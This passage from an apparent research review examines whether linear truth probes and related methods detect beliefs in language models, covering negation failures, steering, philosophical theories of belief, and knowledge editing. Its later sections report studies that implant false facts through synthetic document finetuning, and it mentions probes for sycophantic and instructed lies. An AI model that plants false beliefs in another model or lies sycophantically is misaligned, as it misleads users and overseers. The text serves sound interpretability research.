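Five of the six probes did worse than chance on denials. A probe that read only a, and did as well as these did on affirmed science statements, would have been right about fewer than 20 percent of the denials, so these probes had probably learned a mixture of a and other features.

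Adding denials to the training data helped less than we might expect. For the science test, however, the researchers added only 550 denials to about 16,000 affirmed statements, so denials made up roughly 3 percent of the total. A probe could do very well on that mixture and still misclassify most denials.

CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50 and 57 percent even though its loss fell as low as 0.003. At layer 56, its average output was 0.99 for affirmed statements and 0.01 for denials, although only about half of each were true. The probe had detected polarity, which subtracting averages was meant to hide. That step removes only the difference in averages, and this probe was nonlinear, so it could use other differences. At layer 52, it detected some other feature that had little to do with truth.

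### Can coherence identify truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that hiding polarity better would not solve the problem, because CCS can find any property that differs between a statement and its denial. For example, it might find whether most people believe the statement.

Their formal argument is that the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. CCS tests something slightly different, because it compares a statement with its denial. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither it nor its denial is both true and commonly believed. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would give both a value near 0, and the loss would penalise the probe. A probe for "most people believe this" would avoid the penalty as long as most people believe either the statement or its denial. Even the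 first probe would rarely be penalised on a training set of simple facts, which contains few truths that most people reject.

Probes trained on labeled statements have a similar problem. Researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to verify and socially acceptable to assert. A probe may detect one of these properties instead, and adding denials to the training data does not separate them from truth. Common misconceptions would be a better test, because people often repeat them even though they are false.

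### More varied data and separate directions

According to Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe trained on both affirmed and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and on new types of statement. A probe trained only on affirmed statements failed on denials. Bürger and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the activation at the end of a statement:

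h ≈ μ + t g + a q,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction for a. (They write a as the product of truth and polarity.)

For affirmed statements, a = t, so a difference-of-means probe points along g + q. For denials, a = −t, so true and false statements differ along g − q. The gap between their scores is then proportional to

(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖².

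The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than q, but labels true ones false and false ones true if q is longer. If the training data has equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements, the contributions of q cancel and the probe points along g alone.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, using as many denials as affirmed statements. On topics left out of training, g separated true from false almost perfectly for both types of statement. Ordinary logistic regression, the method in the numbered steps above, was 95 percent accurate on new topics, compared with 92 percent for the difference of means and 85 percent for CCS. A classifier based on g and trained entirely in English was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on English statements. This is some evidence that models represent truth in a format that German and English share, but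 the two languages are closely related, and the researchers did not test pictures.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which reworks CCS to find several directions, provides further support. In Llama-2, it found three perpendicular directions that together encode truth and polarity. One separated statements by *a*, and another by *p*. So a probe that reads *a* may be detecting something the model really represents, other than the statement's truth.

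Which direction dominates depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that q explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in activations and g about 10 percent. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmed statements almost always labeled true denials false and false denials true. By layer 12, the two directions explained about a third each, and in later layers g explained more than q and the probes worked on denials. The formula predicts this pattern. The model may first detect that Paris and France belong together, and only later take account of "not".

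This doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, since those probes used late layers. Possible reasons include the small share of denials in the training data and the older model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on denials depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found probes generalised well across simple logical changes but less well to harder sets of questions.

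### New topics and harder statements

Some truth probes work on material very different from what they were trained on. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. But a probe trained to judge how many of two cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a direction that the two-city probe missed.

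*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance on two sets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

For one set, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a sycophantic lie. But the model may have had good reason to believe a user with a doctorate in mathematics, in which case it wasn't lying, and a probe that didn't detect a lie may have been right.

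In the other set, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the user's expectations and counted as a lie. Probes trained on this set tended to rank ordinary true statements below false ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the sets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that training on one kind of truth often finds a mixture of the two. The joint probe's success does not show that the general direction would detect a kind of lie absent from the training data.

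### Changes in wording

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles, and a probe trained on bare statements sometimes did much worse when the question was present. Different questions produced similar directions, even when one asked for "true" or "false" and another for "yes" or "no". One possible explanation is that the question makes the model prepare a verdict, in a format more abstract than the word it will output, and that the probe trained on bare statements reads something other than this verdict.

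A related method seems less sensitive to wording. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks a model a yes-or-no question about its last message and trains a probe on the activation at the answer. Median balanced accuracy across models was 82 percent when the question was whether the model lied, and 79 percent when it was whether the model was honest or truthful. But each wording had its own probe, so the results show that researchers can train a good probe with any of the three, not that a probe trained with one would work with another.

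### Changes during a conversation

A truth direction can also reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activation at the answer. The probe initially separated factual from non-factual answers, but after the user announced "opposite day" and a few examples followed, it scored the non-factual answers higher.

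The first probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day. They then replayed one conversation in which the model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it came to describe itself as a god. The new probe still worked for most general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but its output reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. In an argument between two characters about whether they were conscious, its output flipped back and forth as the model changed characters. The changes were much weaker after the model wrote a story on a similar subject.

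The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86 to 36 percent, and on questions about chakras from 78 percent to zero. A probe that failed to measure the truth may therefore have been tracking the answer the model would now give. But CCS also became unreliable on general questions, where the model was still 95 percent accurate, so that failure seems to come from the method rather than the model.

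*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a truth probe can fail even when another linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations. If all the training examples come from contexts where the model follows its instructions, they may not distinguish the true answer from the one the model was instructed to give. A probe whose output reverses is then poor evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

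### Control tasks

Even a probe that works on new statements may be accurate partly because it can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this. In a *control task*, researchers give each word a random label, keep that label the same in every sentence, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95 percent accuracy on the real task and 90 percent on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how the model organises the information.

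For statements about cities, researchers could give each city a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. A probe can't have memorised the labels of cities that weren't in its training data, so testing on new topics provides some of the same protection.

Another check is to shuffle the truth labels and repeat the whole analysis. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) did this for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The real labels gave an AUROC of 0.94, and the shuffled labels gave 0.59 on average. The shuffled average was above 0.5 because choosing the best of many layers favours lucky results, which is a reason to measure the baseline instead of assuming it is 0.5.

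However, a probe could pass both checks by reading a property that closely matches the labels on affirmed statements. On those statements, it would do very well with the real labels and poorly with random ones. Control tasks can detect memorisation, but showing which property a probe has learned requires examples in which the candidate properties differ.

### Decodable and used information

A probe that passes all these tests shows that the truth of a statement is *decodable*, meaning that it can be recovered from the activation, but the model may still not use that information. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was readable in the J-lens, but changing it to "French" did not change the language of the continuation.

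Training can also make a probe more accurate than the state it reads. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting stock prices with advice from an uncle who is always wrong. Predicting the opposite of what he says would always give the right answer, but the forecasts would not be his opinions, and he would still buy shares based on what he believes. Likewise, a probe trained on correct labels can turn a model's consistent mistakes into correct classifications, while the model would still act on those mistakes.

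To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene on its activations. *Ablation* removes a direction w from the activation h, and *steering* adds a multiple of w. If w has length 1, ablation changes h to h − (w · h)w, and steering changes it to h + αw, where α sets the strength.

### Pitfalls of ablation and steering

Ablation can miss information that the model uses, because the same information may be available elsewhere. When Bürger and colleagues removed both g and q from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Ying and colleagues used a more thorough method to remove the linear information about one kind of truth, and probes trained on the other kinds still classified those kinds perfectly. If a model behaved normally after either ablation, it could be using one of the remaining directions, or it could simply not use information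 about truth.

Worse performance after ablation is also ambiguous, because the removed direction may contain information about topic or grammar as well as truth. Removing random directions of similar importance would help show how much of the damage is specific to truth.

Steering with a large α can produce an activation that the model would never compute by itself, and the responses of later layers may then be poor evidence of how those layers normally work. The added vector may also just make certain words more likely. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

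Ying and colleagues trained a probe on many kinds of truth together to get a general direction, then removed that direction and looked for directions specific to each kind. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with the specific directions raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 percent on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The direction that best detects truth across many settings may therefore contribute little to producing true answers. But the effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may have done badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test concerned only facts.

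Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same steering intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation. They intervened before the model's answer, whereas their probes read the activation at the answer itself. So even these results don't show whether the model was using the states the probes measured.

### Splitting a probe in two

Researchers can test which part of a direction matters, rather than whether the whole direction does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this in a two-hop experiment with unspoken concepts such as China. Swapping the part of a concept's probe that lies inside the J-space changed the model's answer in most cases. Swapping the rest changed it much less often, and hardly ever when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

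Yet the remainder accounted for most of the probe's variance. A classifier trained to recognise China from these activations could therefore rely mostly on the remainder and still be very accurate, because both parts normally indicate the same country. It would fail when the two parts indicated different countries. For example, if someone changed only the J-space part to France, the model would often answer about France while the classifier still output China.

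This experiment tested concepts, so it doesn't show that truth directions divide in the same way. Researchers could test this by splitting the general truth direction g and swapping each part separately between a true and a false statement. After each swap, they would ask the model a question whose answer depends on the statement, without asking whether the statement is true. If swapping only one of the parts changed the answer, a probe trained on that part alone would better measure what the model was reasoning with, even if it were less accurate on ordinary test statements.

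## When does a probed state count as a belief?

If researchers trained a probe on only the part of a truth direction that a model uses in reasoning, whether the probe detected a belief would depend on what beliefs are. So far, "belief" has provisionally meant a state that represents something as true and guides behaviour. Some philosophers doubt that believing requires such a state, and those who think it does disagree about what the state must do.

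### Accounts of belief

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses several theories of belief. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that to believe a claim is to have an internal state that represents it and has the right causal role. For example, a belief that it is raining normally results from evidence of rain. Together with a desire to stay dry, it leads people to take an umbrella. Someone who imagines rain also represents rain, but in a state with a different causal role.

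On this account, a probe could in principle find a belief, but it would identify only the belief's content. Researchers would need other experiments to establish its role. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models text in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The models could answer questions about both Anna's belief and the real colour. Both colours used the same part of the activations, and a separate mechanism selected the colour that answered the question. When Steele and colleagues moved this part from one kind of question to the other, the output shifted 87 to 95 percent of the way to the transferred value. Finding "blue" there with a probe therefore doesn't establish whether the cup is blue or Anna only thinks it is.

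*Dispositionalists* hold that someone believes a claim if they are disposed to behave as if it were true. A visitor who believes that the tower is east of the cathedral will tend to walk east from the cathedral to reach it, point east when asked, and correct a map that puts it to the west.

*Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that people have whatever beliefs and desires best explain their behaviour. An interpreter has to work out both together, because different combinations can explain the same action. A visitor who walks east from the cathedral may want to see the tower and think it is in the east, or want to avoid it and think it is in the west.

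If either of these views is right, a belief is not a state at one layer and position, so no probe alone can find one. A probe could still detect what causes the behaviour and so be a good indicator of the belief, much as a blood test can indicate an illness that doctors define by its symptoms. But if the probe's output conflicted with the model's behaviour across every situation, the behaviour would determine what the model believed.

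Researchers can also look for this kind of belief without a probe. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs?* describes a project to find the right high-level abstractions for how models make decisions and draw inferences. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options with graded attributes. The choices were systematic enough to predict new ones, but the models had only limited ability to report which attributes drove their choices. Asking a model what it believes is therefore not a reliable substitute for studying its choices.

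### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. The conditions build on their earlier finding that truth probes fail on denials. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | Requirement | Possible test | Example of failure |
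|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Compare the probe's output with well-known facts | The probe does no better than chance on capital cities |
| Coherence | Outputs fit together across rewordings and logically related claims | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" | The probe classifies one as true and the other as false |
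| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works for different subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on the sizes of numbers | The direction is the same for numbers, but true and false are reversed |
| Use | The model uses the state as it would use a belief | Shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask what to take out in the rain | The model recommends an umbrella exactly as before |

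Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.8 to "The tower is east of the cathedral" and 0.5 to "The tower is not east of the cathedral". Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. Someone with these degrees of belief would think 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first claim is true, and 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the second is true. Buying both tickets would cost them $1.30, and they would be certain to get back only a dollar.

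The incoherence could come from the probe rather than the model. The model might represent the first claim as 80 percent likely and its denial as 20 percent likely, while the probe misreads denials. Dividing both outputs by their sum, 1.3, would make them coherent, at about 0.62 and 0.38, but wouldn't show that either number matched the model's state.

Coherence also requires the probe to assign consistent probabilities to combinations of claims. For example, it should not give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" a higher probability than "Paris is in France". Researchers can test this without knowing whether the claims are true. But properties other than truth can be coherent too, which is one reason contrast-consistent search failed.

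Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. Researchers want to know what a model believes about subjects for which they have no labels, so their method must work beyond the subjects they used for training. A method that used different layers for different sentences, rather than one direction at one layer, could still be uniform if researchers could predict from a sentence's structure which layer to examine.

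This makes uniformity look more like a condition on measurement than on belief. A person's beliefs about cities and numbers would still be beliefs if neuroscientists needed different methods to read them. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

Use is the hardest condition to test, because researchers don't know a model's goals. True beliefs help a model whether it aims to inform people or to deceive them. Making a state less accurate might cause a model to give fewer true answers, but that would be good evidence of use only if the model was trying to answer truthfully.

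A state can also meet one condition without meeting the others. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along probe directions changed behaviour in predicted ways, but notes that the directions might still be shortcuts specific to the training tasks. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on factual questions they had not been trained on. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found was good for detecting truth but not for steering. To count as belief-like, a single state must meet all four conditions reasonably well.

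### Truth, consensus and likely text

An accuracy test compares a probe's output with what the experimenter takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein would therefore leave out claims that nobody can label with confidence, such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But researchers would especially like to know what models believe about such claims.

Nearly all the remaining claims are widely accepted. Common misconceptions can help separate truth from popular opinion, but not from scientific consensus, because when the consensus is wrong, the experimenter's label probably is too. Errors that scientists have since corrected could help, though a model trained on recent text will have seen the corrections.

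A perfect belief probe would be wrong wherever the model's beliefs were wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that, philosophically, it may be better to judge a state by whether it is reasonable given the model's training data than by whether it is accurate. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform well. That seems sensible for well-known facts. On harder questions, a probe that was much more accurate than the model's answers might have found knowledge the model wasn't expressing, or learned to correct the model's mistakes.

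A probe might instead track which statements are likely to appear together. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied a one-layer model trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model learned to separate true from false because doing so helped it predict later tokens. Such a direction might represent whether the surrounding text is reliable rather than whether a particular statement is true. Researchers could test this by putting one false statement in an otherwise accurate encyclopedia article. If the direction represents reliability, the probe would probably still classify that statement as true.

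A direction that a model learns by predicting text can still represent truth. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who track the truth about at least some things. A model may likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

### Beliefs in attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions to decoder-only language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, with these results:

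- **Accuracy:** Large models were strongly sensitive to truth.
- **Use:** Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour.
- **Coherence:** The models were moderately coherent, as measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets.
- **Uniformity:** Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains.

The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief according to some standard philosophical accounts, including *minimal functionalism*. Functionalists identify a mental state by the role it plays rather than what it is made of, and a minimal version presumably requires only the main parts of that role.

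The results give some support to this fairly modest conclusion. Mendozza and Søgaard steered along the same directions that their probes used, so their tests of accuracy and use applied to related states. But the results for the other two conditions are weaker. If a probe gives conflicting outputs for related claims, it is unclear which claim the model believes, and moderate coherence allows many such conflicts.

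Training a probe on diverse data makes uniformity easier to achieve, because the probe can find whatever direction works best across all the training domains, as Ying and colleagues' joint probe did. A harder test would be to leave a whole domain, such as medicine, out of the training data and see whether the direction still worked there.

A state can change a model's behaviour without being used as a belief. If steering changed only whether a model answered "true" or "false", the direction might represent the answer the model was about to give. The umbrella test is more demanding because the model has to draw a practical conclusion from the claim without judging whether it is true. Given these four results, it seems reasonable to call the states "belief-like", but a representationalist who expects beliefs to support many different inferences would want more evidence.

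### Competing answers while a model reasons

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines beliefs without truth labels, as representations of concepts that emerge in a model's activations in response to an input. For example, a prompt might claim that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. If representations of Paris and New York both emerge, they count as competing beliefs.

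To measure these, the researchers take an activation from the original run and insert it into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes something that mentions Paris, the activation scores 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They repeat this at several target layers and count a mention in any of the resulting texts. The *belief dominance* of b is the average score over N positions and L layers:

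BD(b) = (1/NL) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_ℓ,i, b),

where ψ is the score for the activation h_ℓ,i at layer ℓ and position i. Suppose there are 10 positions and 20 layers, so 200 activations. If 90 of them score 1 for Paris and 130 score 1 for New York, the dominance of Paris is 0.45 and that of New York is 0.65. The difference, −0.20, favours New York.

The researchers tested Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions that the models could normally answer. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The table shows the median difference in dominance during this reasoning. Positive numbers mean the true answer was more dominant.

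| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in an unrelated statement | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False answer attributed to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer attributed to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False answer asserted, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
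| False answer asserted, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention of the false answer had much less effect than an assertion, so belief dominance does more than detect words from the prompt. The source's reliability also shifted it in the direction we would expect for a belief. However, in both models, changing the instruction had a larger effect than changing the source. An instruction to treat the user as authoritative is weak evidence about the capital of France. An employee given a similar instruction might say "New York" to a customer without believing it. Belief dominance may therefore partly measure which answer the model is preparing to give.

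To test for a causal effect, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it at regular intervals during the reasoning. They stopped before the final answer and measured the gap between the scores of the two answers' first tokens. The gap moved in the predicted direction in 67 to 85 percent of cases for factual questions, and in 67 to 83 percent for a task in which the model had to work out what a pronoun referred to. Chance would give about 50 percent.

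These results show that the activations influence the decision, but a shift in the gap counted as a success even if the model's answer stayed the same. The added activation may also have made the model more likely to write "New York" in its reasoning, which it could then read back. A better test of belief would ask about a consequence, such as which city a visitor should fly to to see the French parliament. If strengthening "New York" changed that answer too, the model would be treating New York as the capital and not just repeating its name.

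The study also tested whether models could report these states. The researchers gave each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 by how strongly one answer dominated, without explaining the labels. The models then labelled new questions with 42 to 54 percent accuracy for facts and 34 to 43 percent for pronouns, compared with 33 percent by chance. When the researchers inserted an activation encoding the false answer, Gemma gave that answer the highest dominance label for 47 percent of factual questions, up from 17 percent. The model apparently had some access to the state, but this doesn't show that the state was a belief, because people can also report what they are imagining.

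### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world by the standards of several leading theories of representation. The models' internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support reasoning, and have a structure that reflects what they represent. Training also selects for states that improve performance, much as evolution selects for useful traits.

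Perhaps their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data did not include the rules or any picture of the board. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit it, even if that board could never occur in a legal game.

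This is strong evidence that the model represents the board. Goldstein and Levinstein note that heuristics also explain some of its legal moves, but the model could use heuristics and still have a representation. However, they don't think representations are enough for belief. Nearly every theory also requires dispositions to act, and it is still unclear whether language models' dispositions are stable enough. Small changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires.

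They suggest two possible responses. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This fits the idea of active beliefs, which need not last from one conversation to the next. But it doesn't help if a model gives conflicting answers to two wordings of a question within one conversation.

The other response is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but doesn't always say what it believes. This could be true, but it could also explain away almost any inconsistency. To support it, researchers would need to find internal states that stay the same while the answers change. The existing evidence is not encouraging. The truth directions that Lampinen and colleagues found could reverse during a conversation, and *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found that 12 models' representations of their own and others'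 beliefs were brittle when the prompt changed.

Agents that write software may provide better evidence of stable dispositions. They can break a task into parts, test their code, and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes a certain file contains an error and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein object that users set these agents' goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training may produce only shallow behavioural tendencies. The first objection seems weak as an argument against belief, because an employee whose manager sets all the goals still has beliefs about the work.

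Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about representationalism than interpretationism, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers can't do without behavioural evidence. The Othello experiment supports this. The probes found board states in the model, but only the change in the model's moves showed that it used them. For beliefs, researchers would need to observe a much wider range of behaviour, because a belief can affect almost anything a model does.

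### Does a belief need an amodal format?

None of the four conditions explicitly requires an amodal format. Coherence comes closest, because rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the probe's output. A translation also preserves meaning, so the condition could cover both "The tower stands beside the old bridge" and 塔在老桥旁边. But Herrmann and Levinstein do not discuss translations or images. Their uniformity condition concerns whether a probe works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. A probe could work on every subject in English and still fail in Chinese, or when the relevant information came from a photograph.

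A model could meet the conditions in every language without using an amodal format. It could have separate English and Chinese states that it always updated together. A probe for each language would then give coherent results, even though the model never combined the two states.

If a single probe worked for both languages, the model would have a common truth direction. However, this direction might only mark a claim as true, while the rest of the activation represented the tower and the bridge in a format that depended on the language. A common truth direction would therefore not be enough to show that the belief itself is amodal.

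Images are harder to test because a photograph is not usually true or false. Researchers could show a model a photograph of the tower and then give it the sentence "The tower is beside the bridge". If changing only the photograph changed the probe's output, information from the image would have reached the state that the probe reads. But the model would be processing a sentence at that point, so the result would not show that it represents images and sentences in a common format.

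Dispositionalists and interpretationists would care more about what the model did with the information. If it sent visitors east when they asked in English and west when they asked in Chinese, they would probably say it had no clear belief about where the tower was. If it sent everyone east, it wouldn't matter to them whether the model used one amodal state or several coordinated ones. Representationalists can require a particular format, and Fodor did, since he thought beliefs involve sentence-like symbols in a language of thought. But a representationalist who requires only the right causal role could accept a modality-like state as a belief.

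## Can probes read stored beliefs, and whose beliefs do they read?

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief-like state concern a model's activations. But most of a model's knowledge is stored in its weights, and many of its activations represent someone else's beliefs. So even a very good probe might miss a fact the model has stored, or detect a belief held by a character in a story.

### How weights hold facts

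A model's activations need not reflect the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris while the model processes a soup recipe. The fact appears in the activations when the model reads something like "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a probe then measures the model's response to those words. If the probe doesn't find a fact, the model may never have stored it, or the prompt may have failed to trigger recall. Failed recall seems to be common, since models often recall a fact in one language but not in another.

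Researchers generally think that MLPs hold many of these facts. In its simplest form, an MLP computes

MLP(h) = W_out f(W_in h).

Multiplying h by W_in measures how closely the activation matches the pattern in each row of W_in. The function f reduces weak matches to roughly zero. Each column of W_out is a vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the corresponding match. For example, one row of W_in might respond to the Eiffel Tower, and the corresponding column of W_out might add a direction for Paris. In practice, a fact is probably spread over many rows, and each row probably contributes to many facts.

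Some methods for editing a model's knowledge try to find the weights responsible for a fact and overwrite them. For example, an edit might change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. If the model then answers "450", the edited weights can control the answer. But the original fact may have been stored somewhere else, with the edited weights overriding it.

The edit may also change one answer without changing what the model concludes from it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, and found that it often implanted one aspect or consequence of a false fact but not a coherent belief. The test was somewhat hard on AlphaEdit, which makes single-sentence edits, because the researchers had to break several paragraphs of connected claims into separate sentences.

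### Implanting false facts with documents

Nobody knows exactly what a model stored during its original training, so researchers can implant a claim themselves. In *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), one model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them.

Slocum and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, usually one fact at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. Their 24 facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

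- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group;
- false versions of earlier events, such as a golfer rejecting a move that he in fact made;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting, for which they chose the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts.

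A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that belief in related tasks. The researchers asked models for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Both prompted models and SDF models usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, though less often when the fact was egregiously false.

The researchers tested whether the models would keep the false fact when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, whereas SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Letting an SDF version of Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

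Models held beliefs in egregiously false facts less firmly. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Although the weights were the same in both cases, a probe applied during the physics problem might indicate that the model accepts the law, while one applied during the criticism might indicate that it doesn't. Neither result would fully describe what the model had stored.

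### Do truth probes accept implanted facts?

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then tested it on pairs of statements about the implanted facts. They counted a pair as a success only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Most facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) passed, except the egregious ones.

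However, the probe gave the same result for most facts that were only in the prompt, even though models often abandoned those facts under pressure. The probe therefore didn't distinguish claims that a model would maintain under pressure from claims that it accepted only provisionally. It may have measured which answer was correct in context, which would also explain why some truth directions reverse during a conversation.

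In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics about which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Without the true implanted facts, the probe could have succeeded just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

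This probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all of the SDF facts about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. We would expect this if the probe measured what the model takes to be true, because the model had little or no reason to doubt the claims that the probe missed.

The facts that the probe did identify are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. One of the probes they examined responded partly to whether a statement was hypothetical and how normal it seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe may have detected an unusual writing style that the model had learned along with the fact.

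### When a prompt acts like training

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effect of SDF without training a new model for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, and put each document's fact in a special tag before the document. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model questions about that fact. They counted a response only if the model acted on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

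On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time, rising to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. In other tests, the trained model sometimes invented supporting details or called the true account outdated. But when a user said that reliable sources contradicted the false facts, it gave them up more easily than SDF models did.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the J-lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the activations. These words were much more prominent when the original model processed a false fact than when the system prompt was empty. In the trained model, they were no more prominent for a false fact in the tag than for a true one. Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that the trained model was not internally representing the fact as false.

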